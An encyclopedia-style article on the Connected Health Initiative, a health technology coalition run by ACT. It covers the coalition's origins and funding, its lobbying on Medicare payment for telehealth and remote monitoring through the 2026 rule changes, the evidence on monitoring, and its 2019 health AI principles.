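# The Connected Health Initiative: ACT's health technology coalition

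## How the coalition began and who belongs to it

The Connected Health Initiative (CHI) is a Washington coalition that lobbies for wider use of digital technology in American healthcare. Its members include software companies, device makers, hospitals and doctors' groups. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a technology trade group, set it up in 2014 and still runs it. CHI began with complaints about how health privacy rules applied to phone apps, moved on to what Medicare pays for, and from 2018 also took up artificial intelligence (AI). The similarly named Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a separate body of health systems and technology companies that writes standards for AI in healthcare.

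### Medicare, remote care and patient privacy

Medicare is the federal insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the program and decides, within limits that Congress sets, which services it will pay for. Those decisions matter to technology companies because a clinic with mostly older patients has little reason to buy a monitoring system if nobody will pay the clinicians who read the results.

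Telehealth usually means a live video or telephone visit. Remote patient monitoring means collecting readings such as blood pressure or glucose at home and sending them to a clinician. In early 2016 Medicare paid for very little of either. Morgan Reed, ACT's executive director, explained why to a House subcommittee in *Smart Health* (2016). Section 1834(m) of the Social Security Act allowed payment for telehealth only when the patient was in an approved type of facility (the "originating site") and in an eligible area, which in practice was mostly a rural one. CMS also had a policy of not paying for monitoring directly. Only Congress could lift the telehealth limits, but CMS could change its monitoring policy by itself, and CHI has lobbied both.

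Actual products fit these labels loosely. One from the San Antonio company AirStrip is neither a video visit nor home monitoring. Matthew Patterson (2016), the company's president, told Congress in *AirStrip as pioneer* that it lets obstetricians follow a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions on a phone, almost live or afterward.

The other body of law in CHI's history is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy and security rules set minimum standards for how providers, insurers and their contractors handle health information. HIPAA usually covers a company whose app feeds readings into a hospital's records, but usually not one that sells a step counter directly to consumers. In the early 2010s, many developers had trouble telling whether HIPAA applied to them or what its rules required for phones.

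### ACT, its name and its money

ACT says it began in 1998, when small technology companies objected to some of the proposed remedies in the US and European antitrust cases against Microsoft. They had built their businesses on Microsoft's software and feared that the remedies would break it up. ACT also says it influenced the outcome. It has since claimed to represent more than 5,000 companies, most of them small.

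ACT says it began using the name "the App Association" in 2008, as smartphones were spreading, and in May 2026 it began returning to its official name. The House Committee on Small Business' *Mobile Medical App Entrepreneurs* (2013), the record of a hearing in June of that year, casts doubt on the 2008 date. Keith Brophy, chief executive of the Michigan health app company Ideomed, spoke there as a member of the "Association for Competitive Technology," and the committee filed ACT's submission under the same name. By September 2014 the group was signing letters as "ACT | The App Association." Since ACT calls the newer name an unofficial shorthand, both names may have been in use for years, but ACT seems to have adopted the newer one as its public brand later than 2008.

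ACT's funding became a public dispute on September 19, 2022, when Bloomberg Law published *Apple Flexes Muscle as Quiet Power Behind App Group*. In it, four former ACT employees, speaking anonymously, described Apple as a dominant force behind the group's policy positions. According to the article, "the vast majority" of ACT's funding came from Apple.

In Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*, ACT confirmed that Apple supplied more than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020, and said Apple was a sponsor, not a member. Gizmodo put that year's sponsorship revenue at about $9 million, so Apple gave at least $4.5 million. That is more than ACT's entire revenue in 2018, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*. Since CHI began, ACT's annual revenue has grown from $3.5 million in 2014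 to $15.5 million in 2024, when contributions made up 96 percent of the total. In 2022, ACT's website also listed Verizon, Intel, AT&T and Verisign among its large sponsors.

ACT's executives told Bloomberg that they consider Apple's views but do not take direction from it. Karen Groppe, then ACT's head of communications, told Gizmodo that the members drive the agenda and always have. But Krista Brown of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, called ACT a front for large technology companies and accused it of taking positions that hurt the developers it represents. As an example, Gizmodo cited Reed's public statement of regret, on ACT's behalf, over a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that let iPhone users sue Apple over App Store prices.

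In 9to5Mac's milder *App Association sponsorship claimed to give Apple undue influence without membership* (2022), Ben Lovejoy argued that Apple, alongside Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, openly sponsors one ACT campaign, on fair licensing of the patents that every smartphone maker has to use. His point answers the charge that Apple's support is secret better than the charge that ACT depends on it, given the share of revenue that ACT confirmed.

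It is unclear how much of this applies to CHI. The Connected Health Initiative's *Initiative Overview*, a slide presentation from 2019 or later, describes the coalition as a non-profit effort. However, the financial summaries at ProPublica cover ACT as a whole, with no separate line for CHI, so they don't show what CHI costs, whether its members pay to belong, or how much of Apple's money reaches it. Apple's share of CHI's budget therefore can't be inferred from its share of ACT's sponsorship.

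Apple appears in ACT's health work. In the 2016 testimony, Reed praised ResearchKit, Apple's platform for recruiting volunteers to medical studies, and objected to the Justice Department's attempt to make Apple alter its software for investigators. Reed tied the objection to patient data, which health apps protect with encryption. Small developers had their own reasons to agree, so the passage is weak evidence that a sponsor influenced the testimony. It does show that the health agenda and Apple's interests could overlap well before the 2022 reports.

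### The letter of September 2014

A year before CHI existed, two of the companies behind it complained to Congress about a different regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. At the June 2013 hearing, AirStrip's chief executive, Alan Portela, asked the FDA for guidance on mobile products of diagnostic quality and objected that competitors were selling inferior products without clearance. Brophy said Ideomed had dropped a sleeve for asthma inhalers because FDA approval would have cost too much, and had built a phone app instead. The FDA issued guidance that September, and Patterson later judged its risk-based approach functionally sound. By the following year the companies had turned to privacy.

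On September 15, 2014, ACT and five companies wrote to Representative Tom Marino about HIPAA. The companies that signed were AirStrip; Ideomed; Aptible, which helps health apps comply with privacy law; CareSync, whose software links doctors, patients and caregivers; and AngelMD, which connects medical start-ups with investors. The App Association published the letter. The date comes from Patterson, who lists Representative Peter DeFazio as a second addressee.

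The signatories had three requests:

- **Usable information.** HHS should answer developers' common questions directly. Small app makers, they argued, do not read the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, and cannot easily hire consultants to explain it.
- **Current guidance.** The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, should update its technical documents and publish examples of acceptable practice, so that companies would not learn the rules through an audit. Its document on remote use dated from December 2006, six months before the iPhone went on sale.
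- **Outreach.** HHS officials should go to developers' own events, often far from Washington, and meet the newcomers to healthcare there.

Most of this was a request for explanation and would not have changed patients' protections. The exception was cloud storage, where the signatories asked whether HIPAA binds a company that stores encrypted patient data but has no key to read it. They also made clear which answer they preferred, writing that most technologists thought such storage should not trigger HIPAA obligations. Companies that sell or buy cloud storage have an obvious commercial interest in that answer.

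Marino and DeFazio wrote to HHS Secretary Sylvia Burwell in the same week, as The App Association reported at the time, and Burwell replied with a pledge to work with ACT. Reed later said she had promised up-to-date information on what HIPAA requires of technology companies, standards to help them conform, more clarity for companies that store data in the cloud, and regular contact to help with compliance. If Reed's paraphrase is fair, Burwell had accepted the substance of all three requests from the letter's six signatories before the end of the year.

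The results came more slowly, and in March 2016 Reed told Congress that ACT had seen "little evidence of meaningful follow through." Reed acknowledged that HHS had recently issued guidance built around specific scenarios, but said it would help in only a narrow range of cases and that physicians still had no clear guidance on whether they could text or email their patients. That July, Patterson told a House subcommittee much the same thing, adding that HHS's website was so hard to navigate that it undercut even the useful steps. Neither witness was neutral, since both were pressing HHS for more and AirStrip had signed the original letter.

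CHI's name does not appear in the 2014 letter. In *Health IT Thought Leader Highlight*, an undated interview in Electronic Health Reporter, Reed says ACT "recently launched" CHI and counts the companies behind the letter among CHI's members. The interview most likely took place in late 2014, because Reed treats the letter as ACT's most recent step and the interviewer looks ahead to the coming year. CHI therefore probably launched around the time of the letter, but without a formal founding date, the timing can't be narrowed further.

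For a while the name referred more to an ACT campaign than to an organization. Reed testified for ACT in March 2016 and spoke of "our Connected Health Initiative." By June 2016 CHI was filing comments with CMS in its own name, and in September 2018 Reed appeared before Congress as its executive director. Dating CHI from its own filings therefore gives a later year than 2014.

### Members and allies

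CHI expanded from that handful of app companies to include members of the medical establishment. Reed (2018), in *Examining Barriers to Expanding Innovative, Value-Based Care in Medicare*, told a House health subcommittee that CHI brought together physician groups, patient groups, device manufacturers, software companies, venture capital firms and research universities. The App Association's *Connected Health Initiative*, a paper for Congress that cites bills from 2022, also lists pharmaceutical companies. The Connected Health Initiative gave the same seven categories in another paper for Congress in early 2025.

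These descriptions come from CHI itself and give categories of members, not names. A single university would be enough for CHI to list universities as a category, and the list doesn't show how active any member is. Outside reporting names a few members. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA, Boston Children's + more urge ONC to prioritize patient-generated data*, an undated item about a CHI letter of April 30, lists Boston Children's Hospital, George Washington Hospital and the American Medical Association (AMA) as part of the coalition.

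The AMA, the most influential of the three, is the country's largest association of physicians and maintains the codes doctors use to bill for their services. According to comments that the Connected Health Initiative (2020) sent to HHS, Reed also sat on the AMA's Digital Medicine Payment Advisory Group, a panel of 15 experts that proposes ways around barriers to digital medicine. The 2022 paper overstates the panel's role by crediting it with producing final recommendations on Medicare's coverage of digital health. The panel can only advise, and CMS decides what Medicare covers.

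Some CHI members are more involved than others. Those on the steering committee help set the coalition's goals for the year and see its drafts first. The wider membership includes the hospitals, companies and societies that CHI means when it calls itself a coalition. CHI describes its positions as a consensus, but a hospital's membership does not prove that it agrees with every CHI filing.

ACT also convened a looser telemedicine coalition that is easy to confuse with CHI. In March 2016 Reed told Congress that ACT led more than 90 companies and associations that met regularly and argued for Medicare to pay for remote care. An organization could sign one of that coalition's joint letters without joining CHI, so the figure of 90 reflects support for the cause at that time and is a poor measure of CHI's size.

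### Staff and the Xcertia board

ACT's people do CHI's work. In its 2020 comments, CHI called ACT its "convening organization" and identified Reed as both CHI's executive director and ACT's president. ACT's filing for 2024 lists Brian Scarpelli, the other person most closely tied to CHI, as legal counsel and Chelsea Thomas as executive director. The two contacts on the early-2025 paper have ACT addresses and match Graham Dufault, ACT's general counsel, and Taylor Downs, its federal policy manager. None of these ACT job titles mentions CHI.

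The same overlap appears in CHI's role in Xcertia, which wrote guidelines for health apps. The AMA, the American Heart Association, the health technology society HIMSS and the company DHX Group founded Xcertia in December 2016. Its guidelines were to cover privacy, security, usability, content and suitability for clinical practice, to give doctors and patients a basis for choosing among the thousands of apps on sale. HealthExec's *Xcertia Announces New Board Members* lists Reed as a new director, alongside people from Accenture, the Mayo Clinic and Partners HealthCare. It gives Reed's affiliation as ACT, but in 2020 CHI described the board seat as its own.

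In the same comments, CHI tried to give the guidelines some official weight. It urged HHS's health IT office to have makers of electronic health records document whether a consumer app meets certain privacy standards. The app's developer would answer yes or no to three questions, and CHI suggested that one cover conformance to Xcertia's privacy guidelines. The other two concerned best practices from the Federal Trade Commission and a model privacy notice from HHS. Developers would have vouched for themselves, and a record maker could have included those who did on a list of verified apps. CHI disclosed its Xcertia seat in the comments, so HHS could see that the coalition helped govern the body whose guidelines it was recommending.

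## Getting Medicare to pay for remote care, 2015 to 2026

CHI aimed much of its early lobbying at the location limits on telehealth in section 1834(m) and CMS's refusal to pay separately for remote monitoring, the two obstacles Reed had described to Congress in 2016.

### The two obstacles

Section 1834(m) dates from 2000, when a medical video call needed special equipment at both ends. Its list of approved facilities included hospitals and doctors' offices but not the patient's home. Because the eligible areas were mostly rural, Medicare would not pay for a video consultation with a stroke specialist if the patient was in a city hospital, even in an emergency. It also would not pay for a doctor's video visit to a patient too ill to leave home.

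Remote monitoring already had a billing code, CPT 99091, for collecting and interpreting a patient's readings. But CMS treated the code as "bundled," meaning the fee for an office visit was supposed to cover the work. A doctor who spent half an hour a month on a patient's glucose readings could report the code but would receive no extra payment.

Medicare paid about $13.9 million for telehealth in 2014, according to *Multistakeholder Consensus Comments regarding Medicare Program* (2016), a joint letter to CMS that both ACT and CHI signed. The whole program spent roughly $600 billion that year.

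### Letters, a bill and a hearing

The campaign's first opportunity was a 2015 law that changed how Medicare pays doctors. It created the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which raises or lowers a clinician's fees according to a quality score, and encouraged "alternative payment models," in which groups of clinicians take responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Congress named "remote monitoring or telehealth" as an example of the activities that should count toward the score. CMS still had to write the detailed rules, so advocates could make progress through those rules without a new law.

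In November 2015 a coalition of health and technology organizations asked CMS for three things:

- **Separate payment.** CMS should unbundle 99091 and pay for it.
- **Credit in MIPS.** Clinicians who monitored patients at home should earn points for it. The coalition suggested adapting an existing test, under which at least 5 percent of a clinician's patients had to have data from outside the clinic in their records.
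- **Waivers.** Groups in alternative payment models should be free of section 1834(m), since they would bear some of the cost of any overuse.

The June 2016 letter had 32 signatories, including the American Heart Association, the American Telemedicine Association, Cerner and Qualcomm. They repeated the requests for waivers and for a wide menu of MIPS activities. They also wanted data from patients' devices to be rewarded in a separate part of the MIPS score, which covered the use of health records. Finally, they asked CMS to adopt a definition of telehealth that did not depend on a particular technology. CMS had some room to do that, because the requirement for live video came largely from its own regulations, but it could not drop the location limits for ordinary Medicare patients.

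The campaign needed Congress for that, and ACT endorsed the CONNECT for Health Act, which Senator Brian Schatz and colleagues from both parties introduced in February 2016. The bill would have loosened section 1834(m) for several groups of patients and providers and paid for monitoring of some people with chronic illnesses. Congress did not pass it, and its sponsors have repeatedly reintroduced it, most recently in 2025. Parts of it became law in other bills. A budget act of February 2018 lifted the geographic limits for stroke consultations, let home dialysis patients have some of their monthly check-ups by video, and gave some alternative payment groups and private Medicare plans more freedom.

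CMS acted on monitoring sooner than Congress acted on telehealth. In July 2017 it asked for comments on paying separately for code 99091. CHI and others filed comments that year, and in November CMS agreed to start paying in January 2018. The same month it added a MIPS activity that gave credit for using data from patients' devices, if patients got timely feedback. Two of the three requests from 2015 had therefore largely succeeded within about two years.

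But 99091 was a poor fit for modern monitoring because it paid for at least 30 minutes of a clinician's own time and nothing for the device. On June 11, 2018, with new codes on the way, close to 50 organizations sent another joint letter about Medicare payment. CMS proposed to pay for the new codes a month later. In September, Reed presented CHI's case at the House health subcommittee's hearing on barriers to value-based care. CMS's comment period had just closed, so the hearing could still put pressure on the agency, but it came late to influence the proposal.

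### From a new code to a payment

A new medical service usually needs a billing code before Medicare can pay for it routinely. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel decides whether to create a code and what the clinician must do to use it. A second AMA committee surveys doctors about the time and effort involved and recommends a value. CMS may accept that value, change it or decline to pay for the service. It proposes its decision in the summer, takes comments for about 60 days and issues a final rule around the start of November. The rule takes effect in January.

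A billing code's value is a number of relative value units, which cover the clinician's work, the practice's costs and malpractice insurance. CMS multiplies it by a dollar amount called the conversion factor and adjusts the result for local costs. A lobbying group can therefore get a code approved and still lose money on it if the value is low or the conditions are strict.

Reed's seat on the AMA's Digital Medicine Payment Advisory Group involved CHI early in this process. The group advises on what codes digital medicine needs. Most organizations first comment on a code later, when CMS proposes a price for it.

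The amounts below are for an example patient with high blood pressure who takes readings at home on 20 days of a month, and whose doctor's office spends 20 minutes on the results, including a call to the patient. They are rounded national rates from CMS's fee schedules for care billed by a doctor's office. Medicare normally pays 80 percent and the patient owes the rest.

| Period | What the practice could bill | Approximate monthly total |
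|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Nothing beyond ordinary visits | $0 |
| 2019 | 99454 for the device ($64) and 99457 for 20 minutes of management ($52) | $116 |
| 2026 | 99454 ($52) and 99457 ($52) | $104 |
| 2027 | The same services, with new values | About $101 if only the conversion factor changed |

In the first month, the practice could also bill 99453 for setting up the device, at about $19 in 2019 and $22 in 2026. In 2018, the year between the first two rows, it could bill 99091 for about $59, but only if a doctor or similarly qualified clinician personally spent 30 minutes on the readings.

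The total monthly payment fell between 2019 and 2026, but the conditions for payment became easier to meet. Until 2026, a practice could bill for the device only if the patient sent readings on at least 16 days out of 30. The 2026 rule added payment for 2 to 15 days of readings, as Medical Economics (2025) reported. A practice whose patient took readings on ten days received about $52 for the device in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. Another new code paid about $26 for 10 to 19 minutes of management. CMS also began using hospital outpatient data to set some monitoring rates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2026 physician fee schedule*, which made those rates depend less on cost estimates from the industry and the medical profession.

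The 2027 figure is an upper estimate. Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule* puts the conversion factor at $32.6286, down from $33.4009, and that cut alone lowers the monthly total by about $2.40. CMS also changed the values of the monitoring services. Its proposal had included lower values for devices, so many practices will probably receive less than $101.

### The pandemic waivers

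Covid-19 led to the telehealth expansion that the CONNECT bill had not achieved. In March 2020 Congress let HHS waive the location limits during the public health emergency, and Medicare began paying for video visits with patients at home anywhere in the country, as well as some phone visits. By HHS's count, telehealth visits in traditional Medicare rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to nearly 53 million in 2020.

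Congress permanently allowed Medicare to pay for remote mental health visits from home, but it has only extended the other telehealth waivers temporarily. It first extended them past the end of the emergency, then to the end of 2024, to March 2025 and to September 30, 2025. Weeks before that deadline, *The Sprint to September 30* (2025), from the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm, ATA Action, urged CMS to work with Congress on a permanent change or the longest possible extension. The waivers lapsed when the government shut down on October 1. Congress restored them in November, with payment for visits during the gap, and in February 2026 extended them through the end of 2027.

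The waivers are temporary, and Section 1834(m) remains law. Unless Congress passes another law, most Medicare patients will lose coverage for telehealth at home in January 2028. Clinics that want to build a service around telehealth at home have had to plan with that risk for six years.

### The reversal of 2026

Monitoring needed no such waivers, and its use grew quickly. In 2020 CMS let a practice's staff do the monthly management without the doctor on the premises, which made it easier to hand the work to an outside company. The company could ship the devices and employ the nurses who read the data and called patients. The practice billed Medicare and paid the company a fee.

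The HHS inspector general, who investigates waste and fraud in the department's programs, reported in September 2024 that Medicare payments for remote monitoring had risen from about $15 million in 2019 to more than $300 million in 2022. About 43 percent of monitored patients had not received all three parts of the service (setup, a device and management of their treatment). This raises the question of what Medicare was buying, though it doesn't prove fraud, since a patient may drop out or already own a device. In August 2025 the inspector general put payments for 2024 at more than $500 million and identified practices whose billing deserved a closer look, such as those that monitored many patients they had never treated before.

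On July 14, 2026, CMS proposed to pay for remote monitoring only when clinical staff employed by the billing practice did the work. Contractors' work would stop qualifying on January 1, 2027, according to Physicians Practice's *CMS proposes to end Medicare payment for outsourced remote monitoring* (2026). The restriction would apply both to the monitoring of readings such as blood pressure and to "remote therapeutic monitoring," which tracks, for example, how well a patient keeps up with exercises or medication.

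Opposition formed within days. ChartSpan's *Save Remote Monitoring Coalition Launches to Oppose Flawed CMS Proposals* (2026) announced a new alliance of providers and monitoring companies on July 23. ATA Action's comment letter (2026) urged CMS to withdraw or substantially change several of the proposals. Alliance for Connected Care's *CMS Should Delay* (2026) warned that the restrictions, together with lower payments, would force practices and health systems to cut back or close programs. More than 200 organizations signed a protest letter on August 24. CHI is not among the signatories, but it often files its own comments, so its absence does not indicate its position.

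The dispute was partly about whether outsourcing caused the suspicious billing. A small practice with 30 monitored patients may not have enough work for its own nurse, and a contractor can spread a nurse's time across many practices. But a company paid for each enrolled patient has a reason to sign up people who gain little. The staffing rule would remove that incentive from some arrangements, but it would also end well-run contracts, and it would not stop a practice from overbilling with its own employees. Requiring a visit before monitoring starts would more directly address the inspector general's concern about patients the practice had never treated.

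CMS adopted both measures, but its final rule of November 4 delayed the staffing requirement until January 1, 2029, to give practices time to adapt (Littrell, 2026, *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*). From January 2027, a practice must hold a separately billable visit when monitoring begins, and only established patients can receive therapeutic monitoring.

The delay spares the vendors for two years but does not change the policy. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that virtual care lobbyists want to use that time to work with CMS on ways to keep the payments while reducing the potential for fraud. ATA Action said the delay "does not resolve the underlying policy," according to Targeted News Service.

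### Does remote monitoring work?

CHI argues that Medicare should pay for remote monitoring because it keeps people healthier and saves money. The 2016 letter included a long appendix of studies of uneven quality. One was an audit of a home telehealth program run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its more than 15,000 patients had 2,365 hospital admissions in the six months before they joined and 1,773 in the six months after. The signatories describe this as about 8 fewer admissions per 100 patients, but the drop was about 4 per 100 over six months, so 8 is correct only as a yearly rate. The audit also had no comparison group, and patients often enter such programs after a period of poor health from which many would have recovered anyway.

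In another study in the appendix, monitored heart failure patients at a rural medical center used much less hospital care than before. The drop was larger than among patients who had declined to join, but no larger than in a matched group of similar patients. The appendix also includes preliminary results for diabetes software from Rimidi, one of the companies that signed the letter, based on two groups of 43 cases.

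Its better evidence includes a pooled analysis of trials with 4,264 heart failure patients, in which remote programs cut heart failure admissions by 21 percent and deaths by 20 percent. Those programs included regular telephone support as well as monitoring, so the reductions can't all be attributed to the devices. A study of Medicare's Health Buddy program found savings of $312 to $542 per patient per quarter, but that program also combined the technology with care managers.

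The appendix also cites early results from the Whole System Demonstrator, a large British trial, including a 45 percent reduction in deaths. In the full results, published in 2012 and 2013, 4.6 percent of patients in the program died within a year, compared with 8.3 percent of those receiving usual care. But the researchers found no clear saving in hospital costs and estimated that the program cost about £92,000 for each additional year of healthy life, roughly three times what Britain's health service normally accepts.

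Large trials of remote monitoring for heart failure have had conflicting results. In the American Tele-HF trial of 2010, 1,653 recently hospitalized patients either reported their symptoms and weight daily to an automated phone line or received usual care. Within six months, about 52 percent of each group had died or returned to the hospital. BEAT-HF, with 1,437 patients, added electronic devices and calls from nurses but also found no significant difference in readmissions. In Germany's TIM-HF2 trial of 2018, with 1,571 patients, monitoring lowered deaths from about 11 to 8 per 100 patients a year. Doctors and nurses watched the data around the clock and could act on it immediately. This suggests that the benefit depends on how quickly someone responds to a reading. Medicare's codes count days of data and minutes of staff time but barely measure response speed.

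A 2024 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* examined care closer to what Medicare buys. It compared about 20,000 patients with high blood pressure at practices that used monitoring heavily with 95,000 at similar practices that used it little. Patients at the practices with heavy use filled 3.3 percent more prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. They may also have needed less emergency and hospital care, though that difference could have been chance. Spending related to their blood pressure rose by $274 per patient. The study was not randomized and was too short to capture strokes or heart attacks avoided years later, but it does not support the idea that monitoring soon pays for itself.

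The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that assesses digital health products for buyers, also reached mixed conclusions. In 2024, it found that most diabetes tools lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more than usual care, and that they raised spending. Later that year, it reviewed blood pressure products and was more favorable to services whose clinicians adjusted patients' medication remotely. Products that mainly collected readings did little better than usual care. The institute's evidence supports paying for some kinds of monitoring, but not the 2016 signatories' broad claim of better care at lower cost.

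### How much credit belongs to CHI

CHI's claim to credit is weakest on telehealth. The location limits were waived because of the pandemic, and Congress has renewed the waivers under pressure from hospitals, doctors, patients and much of the technology industry. Earlier lobbying may have helped by giving lawmakers a list of changes to copy, but CHI was one of many groups that supplied it.

The 2026 delay shows that a group's claim of victory is little evidence that it influenced CMS. NCPA (2026), the association of independent pharmacists, called the delay its own win and cited the comments it had sent CMS in September. ATA Action, the vendors' coalition and the Alliance for Connected Care could all make much the same claim. CMS said it delayed because practices needed time, which is consistent with all of these groups' letters.

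CHI has a better case for having influenced the monitoring codes. CMS could act there without Congress, the public paid little attention, and the 2017 decisions closely matched what the coalition had requested two years earlier. But the AMA created the codes, and medical and telemedicine societies wanted them too. CMS usually answers "commenters" as a group in its rules, so readers can rarely tell whose argument persuaded it. CHI's most distinctive advantage was Reed's seat on the AMA's advisory group, because it offered influence over what a code would cover before CMS set a price. CHI's 2020 comments confirm that Reed held the seat by then, but not whether Reed had any part in drafting the codes that Medicare began paying for in 2019.

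## How AI became a main subject, 2018 to 2022

If 200 patients monitored at home each send their weight, pulse rate and blood pressure every day, somebody has to review 600 daily readings, most of them unremarkable. In September 2018, while CHI was pressing Medicare to pay for this work, Reed told the House health subcommittee that monitoring lets clinicians attend to urgent patients first, "in many cases guided by the software." Reed added that doctors already spent half their time at work on health records and other desk work, so more digital tools would help only if they fit into clinical routines.

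Later that month, Reed told a Senate subcommittee in the testimony *Health Care in Rural America* that Medicare and state Medicaid programs should adopt billing codes to support "timely AI-driven analysis" of patients' readings. Reed had also asked the House for monitoring codes, but had not mentioned AI in that request. The Senate testimony also called AI tools increasingly necessary and cited a forecast shortage of 46,000 to 90,000 doctors by 2025.

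Reed did not tell either chamber outright that clinicians receive more readings than they can handle, but others have said so. At a Boston symposium that MedCity News covered, Richard Milani of the Ochsner Health System said doctors' "fear of data" was real. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), a Washington think tank, later reported that providers wanted AI to manage streams of data that could otherwise overwhelm them. It is therefore a reasonable inference that CHI took up AI because of the volume of monitoring data.

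CHI had other reasons to be interested in AI. Reed told the House that AI tools depend on "massive data sets," and that need strengthened CHI's older case for making hospitals and makers of health record systems share data. AI was also reaching clinics, as in April 2018 the FDA had authorized software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

### The Health AI Task Force

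CHI's work on AI began with open roundtables in 2018. Scarpelli's *Why Does Healthcare Need AI?* describes nearly a year of work by the group that became the Health AI Task Force. That work built on efforts by the AMA, Xavier University and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies. CHI later dated the task force to 2019, so the group may have adopted the name after the first roundtables.

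The AMA prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence," which stresses that software should assist doctors, not replace them. Reed used it in both testimonies. In *To see success with health care AI, target the quadruple aim*, an article on the AMA's website, Smith ties AI to four goals doctors already knew: healthier populations, better experiences and results for patients, lower costs, and clinician well-being. CHI uses the same four goals to judge AI in its principles.

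On February 1, 2019, CHI presented its drafts in Washington to about 40 people from industry, medicine, patient groups and government. Reed and Scarpelli chaired the meeting. The three drafts were a position paper on why healthcare needs AI, a set of policy principles, and a guide to terminology for policymakers. Most of the discussion was about the principles. According to Scarpelli, participants wanted more on voice interfaces, on patients' access to AI, and on the difference between "locked" algorithms, which stay fixed after release, and "unlocked" ones, which keep learning in use.

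CHI published the principles within days. HealthExec's *11 policy recommendations for AI’s role in healthcare* describes President Trump's executive order on AI, which he signed on February 11, as still being planned. CHI therefore had little time to act on the comments, though Scarpelli called the documents "living" and promised updates. The version CHI was still circulating in 2022 covers access but does not mention voice interfaces or locked algorithms.

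Trade coverage mostly repeated the principles. Becker's Hospital Review's *11 AI policy considerations, according to the Connected Health Initiative* reduced them to a few words each, and Healthcare Dive summarized them more fully, but neither quoted anyone who had assessed them. In undated slides, the Connected Health Initiative (CHI) took credit for "driving" the development of an HHS-wide AI framework. HHS published an AI strategy in January 2021, but the slides contain no evidence that CHI contributed to it.

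### The eleven principles

The Connected Health Initiative attached the full text to a later letter. In brief, its recommendations are:

1. The federal government should write a national health AI strategy, because it regulates care, pays for much of it and holds large amounts of patient data.
2. Governments should fund research and encourage private work through tax credits and easier access to data, on condition that those who receive public support share knowledge.
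3. Regulators should use risk-based oversight to hold AI to recognized standards of safety, effectiveness and equity.
4. Developers should design AI around real clinical work and the needs of its users.
5. AI should be accessible and affordable, and payment policies should support the cost of building, validating and maintaining it.
6. Technologists should adopt the ethical norms of medicine, and the law should prevent discrimination based on what AI reveals about a patient.
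7. Privacy rules should protect health information but let it flow for care and public health, with extra safeguards for genetic data, which also identifies relatives.
8. Policymakers, developers and the public should cooperate to make data easier to obtain and use.
9. AI should help relieve the shortage of care workers, and policymakers should work out the balance between human judgment and software.
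10. Policymakers should require the identification, disclosure and reduction of bias in data.
11. Patients should learn what part AI plays in their care, and medical schools should teach clinicians to use it.

Three of these would affect how developers, hospitals and regulators work day to day.

| Principle | Developer | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based oversight | Document methods and results, validate medical uses, and state intended uses and risks plainly | Reduce the risks it can control, given "appropriate incentives" | Match the rules to the risk and investigate reports of harm |
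| Design around clinical work | Build from real workflows and users' needs | Let its staff take part in design | Require such design |
| Bias | Find, disclose and reduce bias in data | No stated duty | Require those steps and keep biased data from harming patients |

In 2022 CHI gave two examples of risk-based oversight, though it set no risk levels. The maker of a digital thermometer need only show that people can use it and find it useful, while the maker of a pacemaker may need a full risk-benefit analysis or a clinical study. The examples offer little help with most monitoring software, which falls between the two.

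CHI also wanted prompt reports of adverse events to "relevant oversight bodies," but did not specify who should report or to which body. In *Industry, clinician groups have different wish lists for AI/ML-enabled device labels*, Schneider (2021) reports that the American College of Radiology told the FDA in 2021 that such reports can miss poor software, because radiologists usually catch an AI tool's mistakes before they hurt anyone. The college asked for a separate way to report weak performance.

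CHI later softened one of its demands on developers. In its principles, it calls for algorithms that are auditable and, in medical care, "explainable." By October 2021, in a paper on transparency, it wanted them auditable "when feasible" and understandable "where possible." This was more realistic, because with many complex models, nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer. But it also gave developers a way to avoid the requirement.

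**Clinical workflow.** Good evidence supports this principle. In 2020, Google researchers reported on a system that screened photographs for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. It had been accurate in the laboratory, but it rejected about a fifth of the clinics' photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. A developer that had studied the clinics first might have foreseen the problem. But CHI did not name a test or document that a regulator could use to check whether a developer had done so.

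In a June 2020 paper for state Medicaid officials, CHI identified three sources of bias in AI: data that does not represent the population, biased measurements, such as doctors' records of pain, and labels that reflect existing unfairness. A well-known example of the third is a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, which predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Researchers showed in *Science* in 2019 that the program underestimated how sick Black patients were, because less money was spent on them than on white patients with the same needs.

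CHI's principle would require a developer to disclose such a problem, but it doesn't define how large a difference between groups is unacceptable. In 2022 CHI said its community was still developing a standard for checking that developers had found and reduced bias.

### A heart failure example

Suppose a hospital follows 500 heart failure patients at home, using software that reads their daily weights and blood pressures and flags anyone who seems to be getting worse. On a given day, five patients are getting worse. At a sensitive setting, the software flags four of them and 10 percent of the other 495, so a nurse receives about 54 alerts, 4 of them correct. At a stricter setting, it flags three of the five and 2 percent of the others. The nurse then has about 13 alerts to check, but the software misses two of the five patients instead of one.

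If policymakers adopted CHI's principles, the developer would have to validate the software clinically, document the results, disclose any bias and explain what could go wrong. The nurses would help design it, and patients would learn that software was sorting their readings.

The choice between the two settings, and who makes it, would remain open. CHI also set no time limit for answering an alert, although trials of heart failure monitoring suggest that speed matters a great deal. CHI wanted incentives for whoever is best able to reduce a risk, but the parties could disagree about who that is. If an alert arrived on Saturday night and nobody read it until Monday, the hospital could argue that it was the developer, whose software sent the nurse too many false alarms, and the developer could blame the hospital for leaving the desk unstaffed.

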